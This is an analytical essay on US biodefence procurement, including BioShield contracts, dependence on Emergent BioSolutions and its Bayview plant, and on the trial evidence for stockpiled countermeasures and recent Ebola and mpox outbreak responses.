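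In early 2003 HHS gave research contracts to two companies. The following year NIH announced that an experimental vaccine based on modified vaccinia Ankara (MVA), a weakened virus, protected animals as effectively as the standard vaccine did. HHS waited until June 2007 to sign a BioShield contract with the Danish company Bavarian Nordic, worth $500 million for 20 million doses of its version, MVA-BN. That was enough for 10 million people at two doses each. The contract also included options worth up to $1.1 billion for another 60 million doses and for studies in children, older people and people with HIV.

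Bavarian Nordic completed its first delivery by July 2010, seven years after the first research contracts. The FDA licensed the vaccine under the name Jynneos in 2019, 16 years after those contracts. This timeline makes VaxGen's two-year schedule look even less realistic. BARDA paid separately for work on a longer shelf life.

MVA-BN needed both push and pull funding. Research contracts paid for evidence that the approach worked before HHS placed a large order, and the order gave the company a reason to build production capacity for a disease that no longer existed. The vaccine also had a clearer role than VaxGen's. HHS already had a smallpox vaccine for most people and bought MVA-BN for those who could not safely take it. VaxGen's product was competing with BioThrax for the same patients. However, BARDA's director, Gary Disbrow, said at the CSIS event that MVA-BN's manufacturer had sized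 production to the American order, which left other countries short when mpox spread in 2022.

The comparison with VaxGen cannot prove that early research funding made the difference. The two vaccines used different technologies against different diseases. Congress changed the payment rules between the awards, and by 2007 HHS could learn from VaxGen's failure.

HHS ordered both anthrax antitoxins and the botulism antitoxin in mid-2006, before Congress allowed milestone payments, and the companies delivered all three. Payment on delivery therefore did not always cause projects to fail, although the botulism project had received $50 million in 2004 to process horse blood and set up horse farms. The public account of VaxGen is incomplete. Langevin said that the company wanted to testify in 2007, but that HHS would not agree to let it do so without consequences for their legal settlement.

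### Dependence on Emergent

VaxGen's failure left Emergent BioSolutions of Maryland, the maker of BioThrax, as the only supplier of anthrax vaccine. HHS bought 10 million doses from the company in 2005 and 2006, then 10 million more, then another 18.75 million. In 2016 federal agencies arranged further purchases of up to $1.1 billion, according to the news service BioWorld (Fitzhugh, 2016).

The New York Times investigated these purchases in March 2021, but summaries of its findings differ slightly. Becker's Hospital Review's *US to audit Strategic National Stockpile after New York Times investigation* reports that Emergent's anthrax vaccines took up more than half of the stockpile's annual budget, while Buntz (2021), in *Amid controversy, Biden cancels Emergent Biosolutions visit*, puts their share at almost half over ten years. The budget was about $500 million a year, so either share comes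 to roughly $250 million a year for protection against one disease.

Part of that money replaced doses that expired unused. In 2007, GAO calculated that HHS had paid about $229 million for BioThrax that would expire in 2008 and 2009. The Defense Department was vaccinating troops with the same product and could have used the older doses while HHS restocked with fresh ones. GAO recommended a joint inventory. The departments broadly agreed, but HHS doubted that they could legally transfer money to each other.

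Emergent has also acquired products that other companies developed. Its annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*) lists the botulism antitoxin and both anthrax antitoxins from the 2006 contracts, which HHS originally signed with two other firms. The company also sells a smallpox vaccine, the smallpox antiviral Tembexa and the Ebola antibody Ebanga. It now has a product for each of the four biological threats that BioShield's purchases cover.

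Emergent also depends on the US government, its largest customer. The company carries substantial debt, and in June 2025 the shares held by outside investors were worth about $343 million, less than HHS once promised VaxGen. If Emergent failed, the government would have to find a new manufacturer for several products at once.

### The manufacturing centres and Bayview

In 2012 HHS chose Emergent, Novartis and Texas A&M University to run the three emergency factories that GAO later examined. The government's share of the contracts was $399.7 million, according to an HHS (2012) fact sheet, and the three organisations paid 35 percent of construction costs. Emergent's factory was its Bayview plant in Baltimore.

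A government team visited in 2018 and found that two centres were using none of their capacity and the third was using 7 percent. A comparable Defense Department factory was using 38 percent, which officials also considered far too low. Officials told GAO that BARDA had spent about $4 million a year on orders for all three centres, while keeping a single plant ready costs $30 million to $60 million a year. BARDA avoided formally declaring the centres ready for development work because it could not pay the fees it would then have owed them.

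Other drug companies could have used the plants' spare capacity, but they feared that the government would displace them in an emergency. They also worried about delays at sites with no record of making approved countermeasures.

When COVID-19 arrived, HHS needed factories quickly, and in May 2020 it awarded Emergent a $628 million contract, mostly to reserve production space. HHS already knew Emergent's Bayview plant had problems. The FDA had inspected the plant in April and found poorly trained staff and inadequate separation between work areas, and BARDA's own review that month described failing quality systems. Emergent began making AstraZeneca's vaccine there in July, before it had fixed all the faults, and later made Johnson & Johnson's vaccine in the same plant.

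Between October and November 2020 Emergent lost seven batches of the AstraZeneca vaccine to microbial contamination. In March 2021 Johnson & Johnson found contamination in a batch of its own vaccine, a problem that affected up to 15 million doses. Production stopped from April to July. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a report by Democratic congressional staff, counts nearly 400 million doses lost:

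- about 240 million that Emergent had to destroy because of poor quality control in late 2020 and early 2021
- 60 million that expired in quarantine
- 90 million made after production restarted

The FDA released more than 180 million doses made before the shutdown. No contaminated doses reached the public, according to KFF Health News' *Emergent Factory Hid Vaccine Troubles From FDA, Congressional Report Finds*.

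VaxGen had to deliver before it was paid, while Emergent charged more than $27 million a month for keeping its factories available, whether or not they produced anything. HHS told congressional investigators that it had paid Emergent $330 million by the time the contract ended in November 2021, but GAO's figure is $506 million. HHS did not ask for the money back, because the FDA had cleared some of the doses.

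BARDA officials blamed the plants' troubles on the lack of regular work, which convincingly explains inexperience. But Texas A&M's centre had been idle too, and BARDA's audits there found poor record-keeping but nothing on Bayview's scale. At Emergent, a senior executive had been warning colleagues about quality "for a few years", and idleness does not explain why, shortly before an FDA visit, employees removed labels that marked possible quality problems. BARDA and the congressional investigators also each gave an account that suited them, since BARDA had been short of money for the centres and the investigators were criticising a contract that the other party's administration had signed.

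GAO concluded that none of the centres had met the goal of producing vaccine reliably for the whole country. Keeping Bayview ready for the eight years before the pandemic would have cost $240 million to $480 million at the officials' rates, about as much as HHS paid for it in the emergency. According to its web page, GAO has since closed its recommendation on risk planning, after BARDA supplied a risk-management document in 2025 and a tracking tool in 2026. Both are evidence of better planning, but no emergency has yet tested the successor program at scale. Emergent sold Bayview in March 2025 for about $36.5 million and kept the right to arrange production there.

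### Capture, or a market nobody else wanted

Critics see Emergent's position as a case of capture, in which a supplier gains so much influence over its customer that public money serves the supplier. The New York Times, in an article republished by the NZ Herald, said the company had effectively cornered the market for federal biodefence contracts. Critics also point to Kadlec, who ran the preparedness office when it hired Emergent in 2020. Emergent had earlier paid him at least $360,000 in consulting fees, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Preliminary Findings from Investigation into Emergent BioSolutions, Inc* (2021). The biotechnology industry's trade association paid for his 2013 brief on BioShield, so the brief's favourable verdict on the program deserves some caution.

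Defenders reply that the government had few other sellers to choose from. Former senator Richard Burr, who helped write the law that created BARDA, said at the CSIS event that Congress had expected large drug companies to welcome the agency, but that they "ran" because earlier work with the government had gone badly. Disbrow blamed the original fixed-price contracts.

The sums were also too small to attract large drug companies. In 2007 Pfizer was spending more than $7 billion a year on research, while BioShield had $5.6 billion for ten years. A 2016 study for the Defense Department, cited by GAO, concluded that the department would not buy enough countermeasures, at high enough prices, to justify diverting a large company from other work. The Institute for Progress' *Why BARDA Deserves More Funding* (2022), an advocacy brief, says that BARDA's small and unstable budget still keeps it from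 working with some of the best companies.

This explains why the government had so few suppliers, but it doesn't justify everything the government bought from them. HHS had to buy licensed anthrax vaccine from Emergent because nobody else made it, but it didn't have to spend about half the stockpile's budget on it. The price is weaker evidence of capture than it appears. BioThrax cost about $24 a dose when VaxGen was promising its vaccine for less than $12, but VaxGen never had to produce at that price, and HHS paid less for BioThrax, about $21 a dose, in the order after VaxGen failed.

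Proving capture would require evidence that HHS bought more vaccine than its own threat assessments justified, or turned down a credible competitor. Published accounts of the Times investigation describe heavy lobbying and a large share of the budget, which make the charge plausible but don't prove it. The case that HHS became dangerously dependent on the supplier is stronger, and it holds regardless of motive.

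A market too small for Pfizer can still attract a small company. When Chimerix agreed in 2022 to sell its smallpox drug, Tembexa, to Emergent for $225 million, its shares fell by nearly 61 percent. BioWorld attributed the fall to discouraging FDA feedback on Chimerix's main cancer drug and to worries that the company was giving up a probably profitable product to pay for riskier cancer research.

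Large companies have joined when a product had other buyers or the government gave them steady work. By 2013 some had taken BARDA contracts for antibiotics, which hospitals also use. Merck makes the Ebola vaccine ERVEBO for an international stockpile as well as the American one, and Disbrow says the extra demand helps keep production going. By contrast, the Novartis centre, which passed to the vaccine company now called CSL Seqirus, received no countermeasure orders from BARDA in the six years before it left the program.

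## Clinical trials: whether the stockpiled products work

A company can deliver every dose in its contract and still supply a product that does not help patients. The government bought many countermeasures when it had only animal and laboratory evidence that they worked. Outbreaks of mpox and Ebola have since let researchers test several of these products in people, with mixed results.

The FDA's *Animal Rule Information* lists four main conditions for relying on animal evidence. Scientists must understand reasonably well how the agent causes harm and how the product prevents it. The product must work in more than one species, unless one species is an especially well-studied model of the human disease. The benefit to the animals must resemble the one doctors want for people, usually survival or avoiding severe illness. The company must have enough data from animals and humans to choose an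 effective human dose.

The FDA considers a product that meets these conditions "reasonably likely to produce clinical benefit". The company must test that prediction in patients if an outbreak makes a trial feasible and ethical. The FDA's list of Animal Rule approvals contains 17 products, counting different forms of the same drug once.

### Tecovirimat against mpox

Tecovirimat (TPOXX) got its first large test in patients after the global mpox outbreak of 2022 began. In several early studies, most patients improved while taking the drug, according to the review *Monkeypox Virus*, but most of those studies had no control group. Since mpox usually clears up without treatment, the uncontrolled studies could not show whether the drug had helped.

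The first randomised trial, PALM007, ran in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from October 2022 to July 2024. Researchers gave tecovirimat to 295 hospital patients and a placebo to 302. All had clade I mpox, the branch of the virus that tends to cause more severe disease. CIDRAP's *Mpox drug Tpoxx didn't speed lesion healing in clade 1 patients* reports that nearly two-thirds of the patients were children and 65 percent had more than 100 lesions. The lesions took a median of seven days to clear with the drug and eight with the placebo. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of recovery, was 1.13 in the drug's favour, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.97 to 1.31, so the drug may have had a small benefit or none. Five patients died in each group.

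Low drug levels do not seem to explain the result. Although 35 percent of the treated patients fell below the minimum effective concentration between doses, patients with higher levels did not heal any faster.

STOMP tested tecovirimat against clade II mpox, the usually milder type that caused the 2022 outbreak. *Tecovirimat for the Treatment of Mpox* (Zucker, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that 275 adults received the drug and 137 a placebo. By day 29, 83 percent of the treated patients and 84 percent of the placebo group had recovered (hazard ratio 0.98, interval 0.74 to 1.31). The drug also did not noticeably reduce pain or clear the virus faster. Enrolment had ended in late 2024, when an interim analysis showed that the drug was ineffective in these patients.

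STOMP provides less evidence about the people most likely to die of mpox. The investigators put children, pregnant women and patients with severe disease or badly weakened immune systems in a separate group, where everyone received tecovirimat, according to CIDRAP's *Tpoxx doesn’t improve on placebo in achieving key mpox outcomes*. Patients in the randomised groups who got worse could also switch to the drug, which would make any difference between the groups harder to detect, but only 29 did.

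*Mpox in Europe, 2022–2026* reports that two further placebo-controlled trials also found no benefit from tecovirimat: UNITY, which enrolled 480 people in Argentina, Brazil and Switzerland, and the British trial PLATINUM-UK. On 29 May 2026 the European Commission withdrew the drug's authorisation for mpox but kept the one for smallpox, according to the European Medicines Agency's notice *Tecovirimat SIGA* (2026).

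### What the mpox trials imply for smallpox

Much of the animal evidence behind the smallpox approval came from monkeys infected with the mpox virus. The trials therefore tested the drug in people against the same virus, and the benefit seen in monkeys did not appear. Timothy Wilkin, later the senior author of the STOMP report, wrote in a commentary on PALM007 that the results raised concerns about using the drug against smallpox, and he called for a "note of caution" about the Animal Rule.

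The main defence of the drug is that patients in the human trials started it too late. In the monkey studies used for approval, 83 percent of animals survived when treatment began four days after infection and 50 percent when it began after six days, while none survived without it. Patients in the human trials started treatment six to nine days after their symptoms began, according to the EMA, and symptoms begin some time after infection. Tecovirimat stops the virus from spreading between cells but does not stop it from copying itself, so it helps less once the virus has spread through the body.

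*Early treatment with tecovirimat against mpox disease in cynomolgus macaques*, published in October 2026, tested this explanation in 32 infected monkeys divided into four groups of eight.

- When treatment began on day 2, before symptoms, only two of the eight animals developed lesions that progressed.
- When it began on day 5, as the first lesions appeared, the total burden of such lesions was about 97 percent lower than in untreated animals.
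- When it began on day 9, at the peak of the disease, the drug had no clear effect.

In the monkey experiment, lesions did not heal sooner in any of the treated groups, even though early treatment prevented most of them. Healing time was the main outcome in the human trials, so those trials could have missed a real antiviral effect. This doesn't fully explain the failures, because STOMP also measured pain and virus levels and found no benefit on either. In PALM007, patients who started treatment within seven days of their first symptoms did only slightly better on the drug (hazard ratio 1.16, interval 0.98 to 1.37), but seven days is still late by the standard of the monkey experiment.

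The experiment has its own weaknesses. SIGA, the drug's maker, paid for it and helped design it, and the staff who counted lesions knew which animals had received the drug. Disease also developed faster and more uniformly in the monkeys than it does in people, so day 5 in a monkey does not correspond to day 5 in a patient.

The human trials also do not establish whether tecovirimat prevents deaths, which would matter most in a smallpox outbreak. Smallpox historically killed about 30 percent of those infected, but only 1.7 percent of patients in PALM007 died. With five deaths in each group, a standard calculation gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.3 to 3.5 for the relative risk of death. The drug could have cut deaths by 70 percent or more than tripled them, and the trial would probably not have detected either effect.

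There is also some evidence from smallpox itself. *Smallpox lesion characterization in placebo-treated and tecovirimat-treated macaques* describes a placebo-controlled study of 18 macaques infected with the smallpox virus. In the main results, published in 2013, Mucker and colleagues reported that half of the placebo animals died and all of the treated animals survived. Treatment began two or four days after infection, so this study too provides little evidence about late treatment.

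Smallpox symptoms appear about 12 days after infection, and the rash follows a few days later. The first patients in an attack would probably reach a doctor with a rash, in roughly the same condition as the people in the mpox trials. Their relatives and other contacts could start the drug much earlier. The mpox results are a good reason to expect less from tecovirimat in patients who already have a rash, but they provide little evidence about its effect in contacts treated early. They therefore reduce the expected benefit of a plan that relies on the drug to save people who are already very ill more than that of a plan that gives it just after exposure.

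### Four Ebola treatments in one trial

Ebola outbreaks are frequent and deadly enough for researchers to measure whether a treatment saves lives. The PALM trial, which began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in November 2018, randomly assigned 681 patients to standard hospital care plus one of four treatments: the antibody products ZMapp, REGN-EB3 (now sold as Inmazeb) and mAb114 (Ebanga), or the antiviral remdesivir. ZMapp served as the control because an earlier small trial had suggested it might help.

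In August 2019 the trial's safety board recommended stopping the comparison because patients given two of the antibody treatments were clearly more likely to survive. *Insights on Current FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies Against Ebola Virus Infection* gives the death rates after 28 days.

| Treatment | Died, all patients | Died, patients with high viral load |
|---|---|---|
| ZMapp | 50% | 85% |
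| Remdesivir | 53% | 85% |
| Ebanga | 35% | 70% |
| Inmazeb | 34% | 64% |

Compared with ZMapp, Inmazeb prevented about one death for every six patients treated, which is a large effect for any medicine. In 2020 the FDA approved both antibody treatments that outperformed ZMapp, based on evidence from patients. Still, around two-thirds of the patients with a high viral load who received one of them died. *Filovirus Neutralising Antibodies* estimates that the risk of death rose by 11 percent for each day treatment was delayed, although patients who come to hospital late may differ in other ways.

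PALM had no group that received standard care alone, so it didn't directly measure the drugs' benefit over standard care. *Effects of therapies for Ebola virus disease* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) estimated that benefit by linking PALM to the earlier trial, which had compared ZMapp with standard care. In that trial the risk of death with ZMapp was 0.60 times the risk with standard care, and in PALM the risk with Inmazeb was 0.67 times the risk with ZMapp. Multiplying the two gives 0.40, a 60 percent reduction in the risk of death compared with standard care. The earlier trial had only 72 patients, so the 95 percent interval for the combined estimate is wide, from 0.18 to 0.89. The paper rated the evidence that the two antibodies beat ZMapp and remdesivir as high in certainty, and the evidence that they beat standard care as moderate.

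All four treatments had protected monkeys. *Remdesivir is efficacious in rhesus monkeys exposed to aerosolized Ebola virus* reports one such result for remdesivir, whose patients did worst in PALM. Remdesivir may still be better than no treatment, since the indirect estimate of its effect is too imprecise to tell. But if Ebola had been as rare as smallpox, regulators would have had only the animal results, which gave little indication that patients on two of the drugs would die about one and a half times as often as patients on the other two. A government could easily have stockpiled the two less effective drugs.

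### Ring vaccination in Guinea

The Ebola vaccine Ervebo also had a trial during an epidemic. By 2015 the West African epidemic was shrinking, and a conventional trial that vaccinated people at random across the population would have included too few cases. Researchers in Guinea instead used ring vaccination, a method health workers developed during smallpox eradication. When a laboratory confirms a case, a team lists the patient's contacts and the contacts of those people. Vaccinating this "ring" protects the people at greatest risk and can stop the virus from spreading further. It needs far fewer doses than vaccinating a whole district, but it works only if teams find cases quickly and trace most of the contacts.

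The trial randomly assigned whole rings to be offered the vaccine either immediately (51 rings) or after 21 days (47 rings). Henao-Restrepo and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in 2017. They counted only cases that began at least ten days after randomisation, because people who fell ill sooner had probably caught the virus before the vaccine could work. Among the 2,119 people vaccinated immediately, none became ill from that point on, compared with 16 eligible people in the delayed rings. The estimated efficacy was 100 percent, with a confidence interval of 69 to 100 percent.

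That comparison favours the vaccine somewhat. The immediate group included only people who had agreed to vaccination and received it, while the delayed group included everyone eligible, and people who refuse a vaccine may also take more risks. When the investigators compared all eligible people in both sets of rings, vaccinated or not, the estimate fell to about 65 percent, with a confidence interval that included no effect. This comparison keeps the benefit of randomisation, but it measures the effect of offering the vaccine, which understates the effect of receiving it. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in *Integrating Clinical Research into Epidemic Response* (2017) that the vaccine probably gave some protection, but that the size of the effect was uncertain.

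Later evidence supports the vaccine. Meakin and colleagues (2024) compared vaccination among people who tested positive for Ebola during the 2018–20 Congolese epidemic with vaccination among people who had similar symptoms but tested negative. They estimated that the vaccine was 84 percent effective, with an interval of 70 to 92 percent. Comparing people who all sought care reduces some of the bias in observational research. However, vaccinated contacts had usually been closer to a known case, which would make the vaccine look less effective than it is. It is reasonable to be confident that Ervebo works well, though its protection may be incomplete.

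### MVA-BN against mpox

The evidence for the smallpox vaccine MVA-BN lies between these two cases. The vaccine produced immune responses at least as strong as those from older smallpox vaccines, which also protect against mpox. In 2022 health departments offered it to people at high risk instead of assigning it at random, so researchers had to estimate its effectiveness by comparing people who got it with people who didn't.

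Estimates of the vaccine's effectiveness against mpox vary widely. Medthority, a website for health professionals, summarises studies in which one dose reduced the risk of mpox by 35 to 89 percent. The interval around the lowest estimate runs from −2 to 59 percent, so on that study alone, the vaccine might not work at all. Using American health records, Deputy and colleagues (2023) estimated 36 percent effectiveness for one dose and 66 percent for two. Navarro and colleagues (2024) matched 3,204 vaccinated men in Ontario with as many unvaccinated men and estimated 58 percent for one dose.

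Sexual behaviour is the hardest source of bias to remove, because health records rarely describe it. Suppose the vaccine prevents 80 percent of infections. If vaccinated men have one and a half times as much exposure as unvaccinated men, their risk of infection is 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 times that of unvaccinated men, and the vaccine appears to be 70 percent effective. If they have half as much exposure, it appears to be 90 percent effective. Either error is plausible, because the men who queued for the vaccine may have been those at greatest risk or most careful about their health.

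Researchers try to choose fair comparison groups. Deputy and colleagues, for example, used controls who had recently received an HIV diagnosis or started drugs to prevent HIV, assuming that their exposure was similar. Still, some people got the vaccine after catching the virus, which lowers the estimate of the vaccine's effectiveness. Vaccinated people with mild symptoms may also have been less likely to seek a test, which would raise it.

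None of these biases would easily explain the whole effect across several countries, and two doses generally work better than one. MVA-BN very probably protects against mpox, but its exact effectiveness is uncertain, and the studies followed people only for months. Its protection against smallpox is still inferred from immune responses and the close relationship between the viruses.

### The dispute over oseltamivir

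Oseltamivir (Tamiflu) shows that human trials do not always settle whether a stockpile was worth buying. The FDA approved the influenza drug in 1999 after ordinary trials in patients, and governments later bought it in bulk in case of a pandemic. Britain spent about £424 million and the United States more than $1.3 billion on stockpiling antivirals, according to 2014 figures from the Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical evidence.

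Most trials had enrolled otherwise healthy people with ordinary influenza and measured how soon they felt better. Governments hoped the drug would also keep people out of hospital and save lives. Much of the support for that hope came from a 2003 analysis of trials run by the manufacturer, Roche, which had not published most of them. Cochrane's reviewers pressed for the full trial reports for years before obtaining them.

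Jefferson and colleagues published the resulting Cochrane review in 2014. In adults, oseltamivir shortened symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. The reviewers found no reliable reduction in hospital admissions, and the apparent reduction in pneumonia was based largely on diagnoses that the trials had not confirmed. Nausea and vomiting were more common with the drug. It prevented some symptomatic influenza when people took it before falling ill. The reviewers concluded that the evidence did not justify stockpiling.

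Dobson and colleagues replied in 2015 with an analysis of individual records from 4,328 patients in nine of the trials. Among people with confirmed influenza, 0.6 percent of those on oseltamivir were hospitalized, compared with 1.7 percent on placebo. At those rates, doctors would have to treat about 90 infected people to prevent one hospitalization. Roche had funded the group that commissioned the work.

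The two sides disagreed mainly about which patients to count. Dobson and colleagues argued that an influenza drug cannot help someone who has a different virus, so including such patients hides its effect. The Cochrane reviewers answered that doctors must often treat before they have a test result. They also suspected that oseltamivir interferes with the antibody response that some trials used to confirm infection, which would make the confirmed patients in the drug and placebo groups no longer comparable.

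Hanula and colleagues (2023) later combined 15 trials with 6,295 infected outpatients and found a relative risk of hospital admission of 0.77, with a confidence interval of 0.47 to 1.27. Limiting the analysis to infected patients favours the drug, but the result still shows no clear benefit.

Outpatient trials could not settle whether the drug saves lives, because hardly anyone in them died. Muthuri and colleagues (2014) therefore examined records of more than 29,000 patients hospitalized during the 2009 pandemic. Treated patients had 19 percent lower odds of death, and the reduction was larger for those treated within two days. Roche funded this study too, and its design has a serious weakness. Patients must live long enough to receive a drug, so some of the sickest are counted as untreated because they died first.

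The Cochrane reviewers were right that governments had bought the drug on weaker evidence than officials implied, but this does not show that buying none would have been better. In 2009 officials had few alternatives, and even a small reduction in deaths would be valuable in a severe pandemic. How much it made sense to stockpile depended on the drug's effect on deaths, which nobody had measured well.

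### Anthrax antitoxins

There is almost no human evidence that the anthrax antitoxins work. The FDA approved raxibacumab in 2012, Anthrasil in 2015 and Anthim in 2016, all under the Animal Rule. Researchers have tested their safety in volunteers, and doctors have given anthrax antibodies to a few patients, including heroin users in a Scottish outbreak that began in 2009. Those cases had no comparison group, so they cannot show whether the antibodies helped.

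Migone and colleagues (2009) reported that the antitoxin raxibacumab, given alone, saved 44 percent of infected rabbits and 64 percent of infected monkeys, while all the untreated animals died. But doctors would give an antitoxin with antibiotics, which already save many patients. In 2001, six of the 11 Americans with inhalational anthrax survived without an antitoxin. The more relevant experiment, described on the raxibacumab label, compared an antibiotic alone with the combination in rabbits treated late. Survival was 65 percent with the antibiotic alone and 82 percent with both. The difference is encouraging, but with fewer than 40 animals in each group it could be due to chance.

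The antitoxins have a sound rationale because antibiotics kill the bacteria but don't remove the toxin already in the body, which these antibodies block. The antitoxins would also matter a great deal against an antibiotic-resistant strain. But raxibacumab's benefit when added to ordinary treatment is much less certain than its success in untreated animals suggests.

### What approval means without a human trial

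Ciprofloxacin is a more reassuring case for the Animal Rule. The FDA approved this common antibiotic for plague in 2015 because it worked in animals. *A trial of ciprofloxacin vs aminoglycoside-ciprofloxacin for bubonic plague* (Randremanana, Raberahona and colleagues, 2025) tested it in Madagascar, where plague still occurs naturally. Among 222 patients with confirmed or probable plague, treatment failed in 9.0 percent of those who took only ciprofloxacin and 8.1 percent of those who had three days of injections with another antibiotic before ciprofloxacin.

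Both groups received ciprofloxacin, so the trial could not isolate its effect. But about 4 percent of the patients died, compared with more than 75 percent of people with bubonic plague before antibiotics existed. So large a gap is hard to explain without an effective treatment. The trial did not cover people who arrived with pneumonic plague, the form an airborne attack would be more likely to cause.

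Two drugs are too few to give a success rate for Animal Rule approvals, and tecovirimat and ciprofloxacin are also too different. Doctors already knew that ciprofloxacin cured many bacterial infections in people, so researchers had a fairly narrow question to test in animals. Tecovirimat was a new kind of drug, and nobody had shown that it could treat any human disease. Ciprofloxacin's approval therefore deserved considerably more trust.

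A drug can be worth stockpiling even if it might not work. Suppose tecovirimat has a 50 percent chance of cutting the smallpox death rate from 30 percent to 15 percent, and otherwise does nothing. It would then prevent an average of 7.5 deaths per 100 patients, half as many as planners would expect if they treated approval as proof that the drug works. That benefit may well justify the purchase when the only alternative is another untested drug. The uncertainty also makes a second drug that works differently more valuable than extra courses of the first.

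Wilkin suggested studying tecovirimat together with brincidofovir, the other licensed smallpox antiviral, and said that field trials might have to begin rapidly in an emergency. Few doctors would give a smallpox patient a placebo, so every patient could receive an active treatment, as in PALM, with one group taking tecovirimat alone and another taking both drugs. Health agencies could write that protocol and obtain ethical approval for it now, so that doctors could learn from the first few hundred patients in an attack how to treat the rest.

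## Outbreaks as tests of readiness

A product that a clinical trial can show to work helps patients only if it exists when an outbreak begins and reaches them in time. The best test of both conditions comes from the filoviruses, the family that includes the Ebola viruses and Marburg virus. Before 2024, governments had paid for finished products against Zaire virus and partly developed vaccines against Sudan and Marburg viruses, but had spent very little on a vaccine against Bundibugyo virus. All four viruses have since caused outbreaks.

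### Zaire virus in Kasai, 2025

The Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Zaire ebolavirus in a remote part of Kasai province on 4 September 2025. The country already held about 2,000 doses of the licensed vaccine, Ervebo, in Kinshasa, and health workers began giving them on 14 September. An international stockpile supplied tens of thousands more. Health workers vaccinated more than 47,000 people, and doctors treated patients with the antibody Ebanga. By the time the government declared the outbreak over on 1 December, the World Health Organization (WHO) had counted 64 cases and 45 deaths.

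The products were ready, and ten days is fast for a district with such bad roads. Their effect on the outbreak is less clear. WHO had counted 57 of the 64 cases by 21 September, a week after vaccination began, and the vaccine takes about ten days to protect people. Isolating patients, tracing their contacts and burying the dead safely probably did the most to contain the outbreak. The vaccine may have prevented later flare-ups, but nobody can measure how many.

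Ebanga came too late for many patients. Seventy percent of patients in the outbreak died, twice the death rate among people who received the drug in the PALM trial. When officials declared the outbreak, they suspected it had already killed 15 people, whom a drug stored far away could not have helped.

### Bundibugyo virus in Ituri, 2026

According to *Bundibugyo virus vaccine*, a web page from the non-profit vaccine developer IAVI, Bundibugyo virus had caused only two known outbreaks before 2026. Together they produced roughly 200 cases. No vaccine against the virus had reached an advanced stage of development. *From market failure to epidemic preparedness*, published by Gavi, the alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, attributes this to the lack of a predictable market and not to any scientific obstacle.

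Congo declared an outbreak of the virus on 15 May 2026 in Ituri, a province in the north-east.

| Date in 2026 | Days since declaration | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 15 May | 0 | Congo declares the outbreak |
| 2 July | 48 | The treatment trial, PARTNERS, opens |
| 24 July | 70 | Oxford announces the first human vaccination against Bundibugyo virus |
| October | about 5 months | BARDA awards IAVI $36 million for a vaccine |
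| 26 October | 164 | The vaccine efficacy trial, Tumaini, begins with Ervebo |
| 4 November | 173 | WHO announces that its advisers want two Bundibugyo vaccines added to Tumaini |
| 30 November | 199 | The first Tumaini participants receive a Bundibugyo vaccine |

By 2 December Congo had 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths in eight provinces, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Three weeks after the declaration, WHO had counted 515 cases, so about 96 percent of the total came later. Gavi's *Can two new vaccines help turn the tide against Bundibugyo Ebola?* reports that the count had reached nearly 11,000 cases and more than 5,300 deaths by 7 November, making this the second largest Ebola outbreak in history, after the West African epidemic of 2014–16.

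Funders committed money quickly once the emergency began. By 5 June CEPI, the international vaccine funder, had committed more than $60 million in push funding to vaccine developers, and Gavi had approved up to $40 million to help manufacturers increase production before they knew whether a vaccine would work. Gavi later agreed to buy up to 1.5 million doses of Oxford's vaccine in advance. The US State Department also gave CEPI $50 million.

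The vaccines took a long time to reach people at risk even though doses were available. Gavi's *The world’s first Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine has entered human trials* reports that the Serum Institute of India had made about 620,000 doses of the Oxford vaccine by 23 July. The efficacy trial in Congo did not give anyone a dose until 30 November, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). During those four months, researchers tested the vaccine's safety and the immune response it produced in healthy volunteers, and WHO's advisers and the Congolese regulator had to review the evidence. These steps protect people from an untested vaccine, but researchers could have done the volunteer study years before the outbreak.

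The 164 days Ervebo took to enter an efficacy trial are harder to explain, since it already had a licence and a long safety record. CEPI's *Final preparations underway for pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial* (2026) reports that the trial was still waiting for ethical and regulatory approval on 13 October. Epicentre's *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC* (2026) dates the first vaccination to 26 October. By then, Congo had started giving Ervebo to health workers without knowing whether it would protect them.

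The Bundibugyo vaccine with the best animal evidence is the furthest behind in development. IAVI is building it on the same carrier virus as Ervebo, and in June Gavi rated its laboratory and animal data the strongest of the three approaches in CEPI's first portfolio. Before it could manufacture the vaccine, IAVI had to prepare a seed stock of the modified virus. *IAVI Awarded $36 Million From BARDA for Bundibugyo Virus Vaccine Development* (2026) describes BARDA's October award, which pays for manufacturing and clinical testing. The other two developers had already begun that work.

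### What earlier funding made possible

The treatment trial could open after 48 days because its drugs already existed. One of them, MBP134, is a pair of antibodies that bind to parts of the surface protein shared by all known Ebola viruses. Bornholdt and colleagues (2019) found that a single dose protected monkeys against Zaire, Sudan and Bundibugyo viruses. *Reversion of Ebolavirus Disease from a Single Intramuscular Injection* later showed that one dose reversed Sudan virus disease in monkeys even when given five days after exposure. An injection into muscle worked as well as an infusion into a vein, which matters in places with few nurses.

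BARDA had paid Mapp Biopharmaceutical, the developer of MBP134, mainly to produce a treatment for Sudan virus. The funding also led to a candidate for Bundibugyo virus because Mapp had chosen antibodies that target more than one ebolavirus species. The same trial is testing remdesivir, the antiviral that did poorly against Zaire virus in PALM, alone and with MBP134. The organisers plan to add maftivimab, one of the three antibodies in the licensed Zaire treatment Inmazeb, according to allAfrica's *Two New Candidate Vaccines to Join Ebola Trial As Treatment Research Advances* (2026).

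Vaccines were harder to reuse against Bundibugyo virus. Ervebo trains the immune system to recognize the surface protein of Zaire virus, which differs considerably from Bundibugyo's. In an experiment that Falzarano and colleagues published in 2011, a vaccine of the same design protected three of four monkeys against Bundibugyo virus. That was a good reason to try Ervebo in people, but a test in four monkeys gives little indication of how well it will work.

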